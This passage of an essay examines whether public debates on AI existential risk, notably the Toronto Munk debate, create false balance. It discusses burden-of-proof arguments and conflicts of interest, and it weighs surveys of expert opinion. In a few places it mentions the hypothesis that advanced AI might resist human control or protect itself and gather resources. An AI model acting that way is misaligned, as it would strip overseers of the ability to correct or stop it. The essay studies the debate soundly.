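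In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adapts a definition of climate change denial to AI. He defines "AI risk denial" as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He argues that climate denial dangerously delayed government action and that AI could leave less time to recover. He compares a sudden leap to superintelligence with the temperature rising by 100 degrees in a week. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, repeats the comparison with climate delay. It contrasts Yampolskiy's own estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe with LeCun's, which is effectively zero.

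The comparison is weakest on consensus. Yampolskiy infers a consensus in the AI safety community and beyond it from open letters, industry coalitions and new research centres. Yet he also writes that AI safety developed outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. He answers that facts are not decided by vote, and that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, just as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. He may be right, but climate scientists agree across the whole discipline that studies the climate. People often go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

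Yampolskiy calls it denialism to deny the risks of existing systems, but he concedes that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent machines, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test them yet. The Toronto resolution was mostly about those future machines, and both LeCun and Mitchell acknowledged problems with present ones, so by his definition they were sceptics, not deniers. He also credits earlier sceptics with correcting the field's first overconfident predictions. Since both sides are biased, he suggests that juries of scientists from other disciplines should weigh the evidence.

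### Price's argument from the size of the loss

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes an argument that doesn't depend on a consensus. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) starts from the ordinary safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks *Nature*'s editors overlooked this rule when they told people to stop talking about doomsday.

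The argument begins with the two ways of being wrong about a danger. People can take precautions against something harmless, or ignore something that will hurt them. When one of these errors is much worse than the other, sensible institutions accept many of the lesser errors to avoid a few of the worse ones. Emergency doctors investigate many people who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts hold the prosecution to a higher standard of proof than the defence, and so let some guilty people go, because they consider it worse to convict the innocent.

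Price then applies this to AI. A false alarm about extinction would waste money and effort and might delay some useful technology, while a false reassurance could lead to eight billion deaths. So someone who wants to set the concern aside has to show that the chance of extinction is negligible, while someone who raises it only has to show that the chance is not negligible.

To work out what risk counts as negligible, Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much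 stricter standard for AI, based on commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He proposes this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out the species.

Multiplying each chance by the eight billion people alive shows why he wants to go so low. A 1 in 100 chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, a 1 in 100,000 chance means 80,000, and even a 1 in 10 million chance means 800.

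Price also asks whether sceptics have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million. She admits a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and thinks that if it does, the chance of extinction is 1%. Her overall estimate should then be

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher than her argument suggested. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. This is a serious problem for LeCun. He says nobody has yet invented the design for human-level AI, so he can hardly be almost certain that it will be safe.

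### Pascal's mugging

The standard objection to Price is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the reward is so large that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. The objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand attention for an imaginary catastrophe by making it big enough, and nobody could ever launch anything.

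Price calls this a reasonable point and gives two replies. First, how seriously to take a warning depends partly on the expertise of the people giving it, so a frightening story from someone without relevant expertise need not be taken seriously. Second, the objection concerns tiny probabilities, but the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

His second reply will only satisfy people who trust those estimates. A sceptic who thinks the worried researchers made up their numbers will not be persuaded by how large the numbers are. So the argument still depends on whether those researchers are competent to judge the risk, although it requires much less from them than proof.

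Yampolskiy's version is more exposed to the objection. He suggests that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", counts against scepticism. The same calculation would justify any precaution and also its opposite. Baum points out that failing to build a well-designed superintelligence could also end in catastrophe, if the superintelligence would have prevented some other disaster. The probability of that is also above zero, and multiplying both probabilities by infinity makes it impossible to choose between them.

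Price's principle therefore supports paying attention to the risk, and perhaps spending money on it, but it doesn't show which policy is safest or that sceptics should get less time on stage. A criminal court, his own example, puts the heavier burden on the prosecution and still hears both sides. In court, unlike in a debate, a judge tells the jury who has to prove what, and to what standard.

Nobody gives a debate audience that instruction. The resolution that AI "poses an existential threat" could mean that AI will probably kill everyone, or that there is a chance worth guarding against. A listener who puts the chance at 2% could honestly vote either way. After the Toronto debate, one commentator suggested that risk proponents should begin future debates by explaining how little they have to prove. That is a sensible use of Price's argument. Using the argument to exclude sceptics would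 be harder, since Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides.

### Speakers with a financial interest

Another objection is that some of the most prominent sceptics work for companies that build AI. Yampolskiy compares the industry with tobacco representatives who told the public that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected climate concerns despite knowing better. He argues that people whose salaries, reputations and shares depend on unobstructed development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He says any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest. He wants developers to bear the burden of proving their systems safe, though he admits that this is a very high standard, since nobody can prove even that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone.

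LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke in Toronto. Karl von Wendt, a risk proponent who wrote a long analysis of the debate, wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or was part of his job. Another critic thought LeCun and Meta deserved less credit, citing Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and its products' effects on teenagers' mental health. This is relevant because LeCun's case relied on engineers and companies behaving sensibly. But neither man argued that the organisers should have excluded LeCun.

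LeCun also had an interest largely separate from Meta's finances: he was promoting his own research programme, which he believed would lead to controllable AI. One viewer, who called himself an AI doom sceptic and thought LeCun had argued well, still suspected that LeCun had misled the audience a little by not telling them this plan was speculative. The moderator or an opponent could have asked him how speculative it was.

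A rule against speakers with a financial interest would not have excluded Mitchell, who made the more dismissive case and worked at an independent research institute. It would exclude the heads of AI companies who warn of extinction and, if applied strictly, Yampolskiy, who acknowledges that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished. Risk proponents and ethics critics also disagree about what serves the companies' interests. Yampolskiy thinks reassurance does, while Gebru thinks alarm does.

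### The Toronto vote

Von Wendt, who described himself as heavily biased, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He was dismayed to see in the recording that support for the resolution had apparently fallen from 67% to 61%. At the start, 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Von Wendt did not know how many had replied, and he accepted that the difference could be random error.

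The final figure was higher than the 61% that von Wendt reported. Munk Debates gives a swing of three points from 67%, which implies a final vote of about 64%, although some accounts give 63%. In a notice six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. This is misleading because a swing is a net figure, and many more people may have changed their minds in opposite directions.

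A swing of that size also doesn't show that the sceptics argued better. One reader of von Wendt's analysis pointed out that the larger side has more people to lose. If the same proportion of each side, *x*, switches, the 67% lose 0.67*x* and gain 0.33*x*, for a net loss of 0.34*x*. So even if both sides were equally persuasive, the majority would fall by three points if about 9% of each side switched, and by six points if about 18% did. Since votes are also missing, the result gives almost no evidence of who won the argument. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI posed an existential threat.

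### Losing a debate and lending respectability

Most risk proponents who complained about the evening objected to how it went. Von Wendt thought his side should have explained early why a capable machine might seek power, and should have answered the familiar argument that people have always feared new technology. He suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, to make Bengio look moderate. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky would be a terrible choice for that format, and another doubted that he would do any better.

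Another risk proponent complained that the two sides had talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with the danger, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would deal with it. The critic compared this to fires in cities. An outsider who sees that fires rarely spread from street to street might conclude that they are no great problem, but they rarely spread partly because the fire chief thinks about them constantly. The speakers also kept turning to whether, and how soon, today's language models would lead to dangerous AI, although the resolution mentioned neither question. A clearer resolution and a stricter moderator would have helped.

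Explicit complaints that the debate gave the sceptics undeserved standing are rare. Von Wendt came closest, worrying that the debate had looked balanced to outsiders when to him it was obvious that only one side was arguing from science. The reader who explained the voting arithmetic added that even a very fringe view benefits from equal time in a debate. Someone else guessed that people with no strong opinion drift towards an even split when both teams sound equally clever. All three were describing how a debate can give a view legitimacy, but none concluded that the event should not have taken place. Von Wendt called it fair and very professionally moderated, and urged people to watch it.

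Between 2023 and 2026, no prominent risk proponent seems to have argued at length for refusing to debate sceptics or people who work for AI companies. Risk proponents could make this strong form of the complaint, given what they believe, but they mostly have not.

They have generally accepted invitations instead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has criticised denial within the AI community in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes with approval. In the same book, Russell wrote that the issue "deserves a public debate of the highest quality". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) reports that he debated Mitchell in an episode of the Munk podcast, more than two years before the Toronto event.

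Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 and then discussed arguments about the danger with a facilitator, in what *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes as a two-sided conversation. The 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event gave a median risk estimate of 70% afterwards. The audience for a book with that title is unlikely to be representative of the public, but hearing some counterarguments evidently did not reassure most of them.

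Risk proponents may complain less than ethics critics because they had more to gain. Some who discussed the Toronto debate were pleased that it had made extinction a normal subject for public argument. The debate gave half of the stage to a group that many people regarded as cranks, and it would have been odd for that group to object that a Turing Award winner got the other half.

That could change if professional sceptics appear. Baum passed on a warning to climate scientists against debating professional deniers, who tend to be better debaters, especially on television, even though their arguments are worse. He thought the same might apply to superintelligence if a similar class of professional debaters ever emerged. LeCun and Mitchell do not fit that description because both are working researchers.

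## The case for holding the debates

### Why the speakers went to Toronto

Munk Debates advertised Griffiths's interviews with the four Toronto speakers partly as a chance to learn why they wanted to take part. In the transcripts that The Hub published, only Bengio answers that outright. Griffiths had suggested that people were failing on climate change and might fail again on AI. "I have to try my best," Bengio replied, "and that's why I'm having this debate." He said climate activists carry on because they can still reduce the damage, even though the world should have acted 20 years ago.

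Tegmark said he spoke about the risk in general because he still saw hope of an amazing future with AI that people control. Mitchell agreed with Griffiths that she was there because she thought the resolution was wrong, though she added that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years. LeCun wanted to describe a controllable design of his own as well as make his engineering argument. He told Griffiths that he had not built it and so did not know whether it worked, a caveat that one viewer later accused him of keeping from the audience.

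They went to persuade people, and none of them told Griffiths that the other side deserved a hearing. Persuading people is a good reason for a speaker to accept an invitation, but it can't justify the organiser's decision to hold the event, because someone with a baseless view would have the same reason to accept.

### What the organiser wanted

*Championing civil and substantive public debate* describes Munk Debates' mission as helping the world rediscover the art of civil and substantive debate by bringing prominent thinkers together on big issues. *Modelling civil discourse in a polarized world* gives much the same reason for the series at UBC Okanagan, a Canadian university campus that held a public debate called "AI and us" in March 2026. Civil disagreement is worth practising, but that reason would justify a debate on almost anything, including whether vaccines cause autism.

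Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had chosen "existential" because it set a high bar. The word sets that bar for how bad the outcome must be, but not for how likely it is. The Munk Debates page for the event also describes a much wider subject than the resolution, listing deepfakes, mass propaganda and the power of the companies that control the technology before loss of control of AI.

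The organiser's interest in AI risk predates the excitement over ChatGPT. In February 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT came out, it held a podcast debate between Russell and Mitchell on the resolution that the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

### Qualified people disagree

A better defence is that well-qualified people disagree about the risk, and an organiser who hides this misleads the audience. On this view, a panel with no sceptic, like the one Senator Sanders held, gives a more distorted picture than the Toronto debate did.

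The interviews contain a small example of what goes wrong when only one side is present. Bengio told Griffiths that LeCun was among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in just a few years. LeCun gave a different impression in his own interview, saying that researchers were still missing essential components and that machines would not take over "anytime soon". When Griffiths asked Tegmark about LeCun's forecasts, Tegmark said that LeCun should speak for himself, which a debate would allow him to do.

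*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examined disagreements about AI risk among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. The study used several language models to break down the guests' arguments and sort their premises into current facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. It then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to assess whether one person could consistently hold both.

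On existential risk, 82% of 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships, where people who sound opposed are often making compatible points. The extinction dispute was also mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative machines the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

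An audience can learn from this dispute because evidence bears on it and the speakers disagree about more than values. Fridman chose the guests, however, so the study can't show how many experts are on each side. It supports holding a debate but doesn't show that each side should get half the seats.

It is unclear why the opponents need to meet. In an earlier project, researchers brought experts with opposing views together for months of structured discussion, and the experts barely changed their minds. One evening in a concert hall is unlikely to change them more. Koçak and colleagues think the benefit goes to onlookers, and they mapped the dispute from separate interviews. They concede, though, that in a real exchange the speakers could clear up some differences and discover others. A debate can therefore add something, provided the moderator makes the speakers answer each other.

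### Voters have to decide anyway

Conjecture's *A standing offer for public debates on AI* makes the most ambitious claims for debating in public. Most staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. The company invites people who disagree to debate it, preferably live on YouTube or Twitch. It argues that debates spread truth by filtering out weak arguments, and that people who argue in public have to stay consistent or change their minds when the evidence changes.

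One reader replied that public debates very rarely converge on the truth, because many claims that sound good on stage fail under careful analysis. That seems right about any single debate. Conjecture also gives priority to opponents with more reach or prominence, which makes sense for influencing the public but is a poor way to find the best counterarguments.

The point about consistency is more promising, because people who speak in public leave predictions that others can check. LeCun bet in June 2023 that language models of the current type would disappear within five years. With about a year and a half left, the leading systems are still language models. The people Tegmark mentioned, who expected superhuman AI within two years, were wrong. But both men made these remarks in one-to-one interviews, so people can put forecasts on record without a debate.

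A more modest argument is that debates can inform voters even if they don't find the truth. AI policy will affect everyone, and voters will have to judge proposals such as Sanders's ban on superintelligence whether or not anyone has explained the case for and against them. Koçak and colleagues warn that if people don't understand what the opponents disagree about, opinion and policy will follow swings in public attention instead of new information. If the debates stopped, companies would still promote their products and campaigners would still make films, usually with nobody there to answer them. Researchers have run experiments on whether leaving a speaker unopposed does more harm than debating them.

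This argument is convincing but limited, because it applies just as well to biased software or surveillance. An AI ethics critic can accept all of it and still ask to debate a different resolution.

Activists can also run debates themselves. Liron Shapira, a software engineer and startup founder, hosts an online show called Doom Debates. In *AI Doom with Claire Berlinski*, he says he does it because the stakes are enormous and there is little high-quality debate. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he says the show's mission is to lower "P(Doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. He also says it is shifting the range of respectable opinion so that everyone will be expected to have a thoughtful position on extinction, ideally one that puts the risk at 1% or higher.

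Ethics critics say debates make the fear of extinction respectable, and Shapira, a debate host, says he hopes they will. He is at least open about this, and his guests can still argue well. But the appeal to informed citizens is more persuasive from an organiser with no stake in what they conclude.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes the most developed academic case for structured disagreement, though it concerns a slightly different dispute, between AI ethics and AI safety, the field where many risk proponents work. It describes four ways researchers in one field can deal with the other.

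Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other field. It can expose hidden assumptions, including those about who counts as an expert, but it often turns into personal attacks and leaves people more entrenched. In disengagement, researchers continue their technical work and refuse to discuss the substance of the dispute. This avoids open conflict and may protect their funding, but it leaves each field with a caricature of the other, and governments may make worse decisions as a result.

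Compartmentalised coexistence is more polite. Researchers from both fields attend the same conference, state their priorities and avoid each other's difficult questions. They can then present a united front to regulators, but they overlook problems that belong to both fields and repeat work already done in the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the fourth mode, critical bridging, in which people set out their disagreements, including those they can't reconcile, and collaborate where they can. This mode has drawbacks too. A forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of research, and where the fields want incompatible things, bridging might produce weaker rules than either field would have demanded alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that the other modes may suit some situations better.

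They list debate formats under critical bridging as a form of "structured disagreement", together with adversarial workshops and joint attempts to find a system's faults, because bridging requires people to confront the points of friction that coexistence lets them avoid. But bridging also involves defining shared problems and building things together, such as tests or standards, and a public debate that ends with a vote does neither. If the speakers spend the debate questioning each other's motives, it is radical confrontation, even with a moderator present.

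The paper's evidence comes from published research and doesn't test debates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 research papers from the two fields and had a language model score nearly all of them for how far they engaged with the other field and how far they combined its concerns with their own. Of the scored papers, 95.4% showed disengagement, while 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because an engineer who writes about noisy data without mentioning racial bias counts as disengaged even though she hasn't refused to discuss anything.

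Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields share many problems, among them systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their results on catastrophic risk give less support to extinction debates. About 44% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discussed catastrophe and how to frame it, compared with 21% of the coexistence papers. The fields already argue about this subject more than most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see more room for new work on questions such as what safety tests can establish, or whether a filter against toxic language makes a model biased against marginalised groups. An organiser following their model might choose a resolution about whether to trust AI companies' safety tests.

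### Whether there are two sides

Debates between two camps assume that the camps exist. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue that this picture is false and helps to create the conflict it describes. They say that news outlets and social media overstate the quarrel between ethics and safety, and that people then sort themselves into those two groups. As fewer people hold mixed views, each group becomes easier to stereotype. The groups also lose "surprising validators", people trusted by their own side who admit that the other side is right about something. Bristow et al. fear that division could undermine the response to AI, as it did with climate change and Covid.

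They point out that the real range of opinion includes accelerationists, security specialists, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries, and that both the left and the right contain people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. (Bender rejects the two-camp picture too, but on the ground that the groups were never one to begin with.)

The division is not purely a media invention, however. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which found that links ran mostly within AI safety or within AI ethics and that connections between the two fields were fragile. The expert survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two clusters of belief. Experts who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that AI would remain a tool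 without goals of its own and that people could switch it off. The other cluster saw AI as an agent that might resist control. This split between risk sceptics and risk proponents, which the Toronto debate also used, cuts across the split between ethics and safety. Neither finding shows what caused the division, so years of two-camp coverage may still have made it worse.

Bristow and colleagues recommend adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree work together to identify and test the assumptions behind their dispute. They also describe the likelihood of out-of-control AI as arguably one of the root differences between AI ethics and AI safety. A debate about that likelihood would therefore address an existing disagreement.

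Their criticism does count against treating a yes or no answer as membership of a camp. Mitchell and LeCun sat together because they gave the same answer to one question. *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)* applies the same warning to the tension between accelerationists and more cautious people, which is closer to what the Toronto audience saw.

A moderator can ask speakers which of the other side's arguments they take most seriously, as Griffiths did at the end of each interview. LeCun said he had thought a great deal about how to design AI for safety. Mitchell said malicious people using AI was the only plausible route to disaster, although she did not believe it would lead to extinction. Tegmark and Bengio talked about growing public concern and the need for regulation, and neither named an argument against his own position. The audience would have learned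 more from those answers than from the vote.

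## Whether there is an expert consensus to misrepresent

People on both sides say the experts agree with them. Maréchal told Bender and Hanna's listeners that there was an overwhelming scientific consensus against the idea that AI could cause extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is a significant threat. Its evidence includes a survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. That minority falls short of the consensus the paper claims, but it is far too large for Maréchal to be right.

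### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The 38% comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everybody they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percentage points among possible long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad was 5%. The mean was 9% because a minority of high answers pulled it up.

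For the second question, each respondent received one of three wordings at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

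These answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes it, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Respondents were evidently giving rough impressions.

Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on these three wordings, compared with 38% on the first question, where 58% gave at least 5% and one in ten gave at least 25%. But 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Many researchers therefore hold views that a debate would assign to opposing sides. They agreed more about what to do, since 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

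According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that January were all variations on the claim that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure was the median of very widely spread answers, not an estimate the researchers had worked out together.

With a 15% response rate, the results could be skewed by frightened people being keener to answer. In the extreme case, if every researcher who didn't respond would have answered below 10%, the 38% would shrink to about 6%. Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, that she offered payment to attract people with no special interest, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little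 about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median risk of 5%. She concedes that safety researchers are more likely to take part and that a few people refuse because they disapprove, so some bias probably remains, but it would have to be enormous to hide a consensus that the risk is negligible.

### What surveys have added since

The largest survey since then seems at first to contradict Grace. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk. The researchers collected the answers in June and July 2024, more than a year and a half before they published in March 2026.

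The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't show that, because a researcher who puts extinction at 10% but worries more about disinformation would count among the 97% who didn't name existential threat. Only 11% gave the most common answer, malicious use, and that doesn't mean the other 89% are unconcerned about it. Another 4% named alignment and control, which is what many risk proponents mean when they talk about the danger.

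O'Donovan and colleagues do provide good evidence about priorities. Of their respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. An organiser who presented researchers in general as terrified would misrepresent them. Grace's respondents had similar priorities when she asked about concern instead of probability, with 86% thinking the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

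Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace replies that her response rate was much higher. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed are about 4% of the 99,516 they invited.

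O'Donovan and colleagues cite two smaller, more specialised surveys. In a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while about 10% were sceptical of AI's effects altogether. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which is close to LeCun's position in Toronto. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a smaller survey of 111 experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, and it is one of the main reasons risk proponents give for expecting trouble.

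In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, so a high figure is unsurprising.

It is hard to say how much ordinary researchers' views have changed. Grace asked nearly the same questions in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their medians for extinction didn't change, and the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents evidently did not become more afraid of powerful AI when they expected it sooner. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem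 to have published the results, so there is no comparable figure for 2025 or 2026. Quoting the 5% median as the field's current view therefore means relying on opinions given before most of the systems now in use existed.

### How researchers measured the climate consensus

The usual figure for agreement that humans are causing global warming is 97%, both among scientists who publish on climate and in the relevant peer-reviewed papers (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*). The public thinks the agreement is much weaker, with average estimates of 57% to 67% in recent studies.

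In the best-known count of papers, led by Cook in 2013, volunteers read the abstracts of almost 12,000 papers on climate change or global warming and classified each by whether it accepted, rejected or took no position on human causes. About two-thirds took no position, and 97% of the rest accepted that humans were causing the warming. Other researchers questioned climate scientists directly, but they too asked about the cause of warming that instruments had already recorded, not the odds of an event without precedent.

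The same method would give a misleading answer for AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that risk sceptics have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, while risk proponents have written books and scholarly papers. A count of papers that take a position would probably make the proponents look close to unanimous. People who think a subject is silly seldom write papers about it, whereas climate scientists who doubted the human role in climate change still had ordinary research to publish.

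The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is a rough counterpart to the climate panel's reports. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. A debate speaker who claimed that current chatbots could take over would contradict that assessment. The assessment doesn't settle what later systems might do, which is what the Toronto speakers mostly disagreed about.

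### Ten seats on a panel

If an organiser filled ten seats in proportion to expert opinion, the 97% of experts who accept human-caused climate change would get 9.7 seats, which rounds to all ten. The panel would need at least 17 seats for the dissenters' share to round up to one.

For AI the organiser has to choose a proposition first. The figures below come from Grace's 2023 respondents.

| Proposition | Share who would agree | Seats for | Seats against |
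|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing global warming | 97% | 10 | 0 |
| Extinction from AI is likely | at most 10% | 0 or 1 | 9 or 10 |
| The risk is at least 10% | 38% to 51% | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 |
| The risk is negligible | at most 42% | 4 or fewer | 6 or more |

Grace and colleagues did not publish the share who thought extinction more likely than not. But only one in ten gave an extremely bad outcome even a 25% chance, so one seat is more than that group's share. Answers were somewhat higher on the questions that mentioned only extinction and disempowerment, which might justify a second seat. The 42% in the last row gave less than a 5% chance. Someone who says 4% hardly thinks the risk is negligible, and if Price is right that even a very small probability of extinction deserves attention, perhaps almost none of the 42% should be counted as thinking so.

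The risk proponents are a small minority on the first AI proposition, close to half on the second, and outnumber the sceptics on the third. The researchers' views are the same in every row, and only the organiser's wording changes.

The Toronto resolution was vague enough to fit any of the three. If it meant that extinction was likely, giving Bengio and Tegmark two of the four seats badly overstated the support for their side. If it meant a risk of at least 10%, or just a non-negligible one, allocating the seats in proportion to support would give each side two, after rounding. On those readings the line-up was about as fair as four seats allow, and neither side has good grounds to complain of false balance.

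The two-team format used in Toronto also left out people with intermediate estimates. About a fifth of Grace's respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more but below 10%. A ten-seat panel that reflected the survey would give them two seats, with four for people who put the risk higher and four for people who put it lower.

### Who counts as an expert

These seats are based on a survey of people who publish machine-learning research. If the panel instead reflected the leaders at the February 2026 summit, at least seven of the ten seats would go to people who put the risk at 10% or more, since three-quarters of those leaders gave 14% or higher. (Their question covered every cause of extinction, not only AI.) A panel based on forecasters would be different again. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, reports that users of the prediction site Metaculus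 gave a mean of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

Each group has some claim to expertise, but also a weakness. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but as Grace and colleagues admit, they have no special skill at forecasting or judging the non-technical factors. Safety specialists have studied the arguments most closely, but they are largely self-selected. Good forecasters have a record on questions that resolve within a few years, but their success may not carry over to predicting extinction. In one forecasting tournament that included both specialists and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

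Selecting people by their interest in a subject can affect survey results even more than selecting them by expertise. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, audience members who answered the survey before Soares spoke at Harvard gave a mean risk estimate of 50.5%, about three times the mean among the researchers Grace surveyed on a very similar question.

Social scientists, who study how institutions respond to new technology, are the most obvious omission. O'Donovan and colleagues included some who study AI, but give no separate results for them. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. On that view, an organiser should be wary of confident executives and campaigners, and should look for working researchers instead.

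Nobody is an expert on the whole question, so ranking speakers by credentials, as Weiss-Blatt does, won't settle who should be on the panel. An organiser can at least tell the audience whose opinions a statistic represents, since "half of AI researchers" is a different claim from "half of the people who work on preventing AI disasters".

### Whether agreement about the future is evidence

Climate scientists agree because separate lines of evidence, such as temperature records and measurements of the atmosphere, support the same conclusions. If one scientist misread the data, other scientists' measurements would eventually expose the error. AI researchers who predict extinction, or rule it out, can't be corrected this way because they have no past cases to learn from. If most of them have read the same few arguments, a thousand similar answers may contain little more information than ten.

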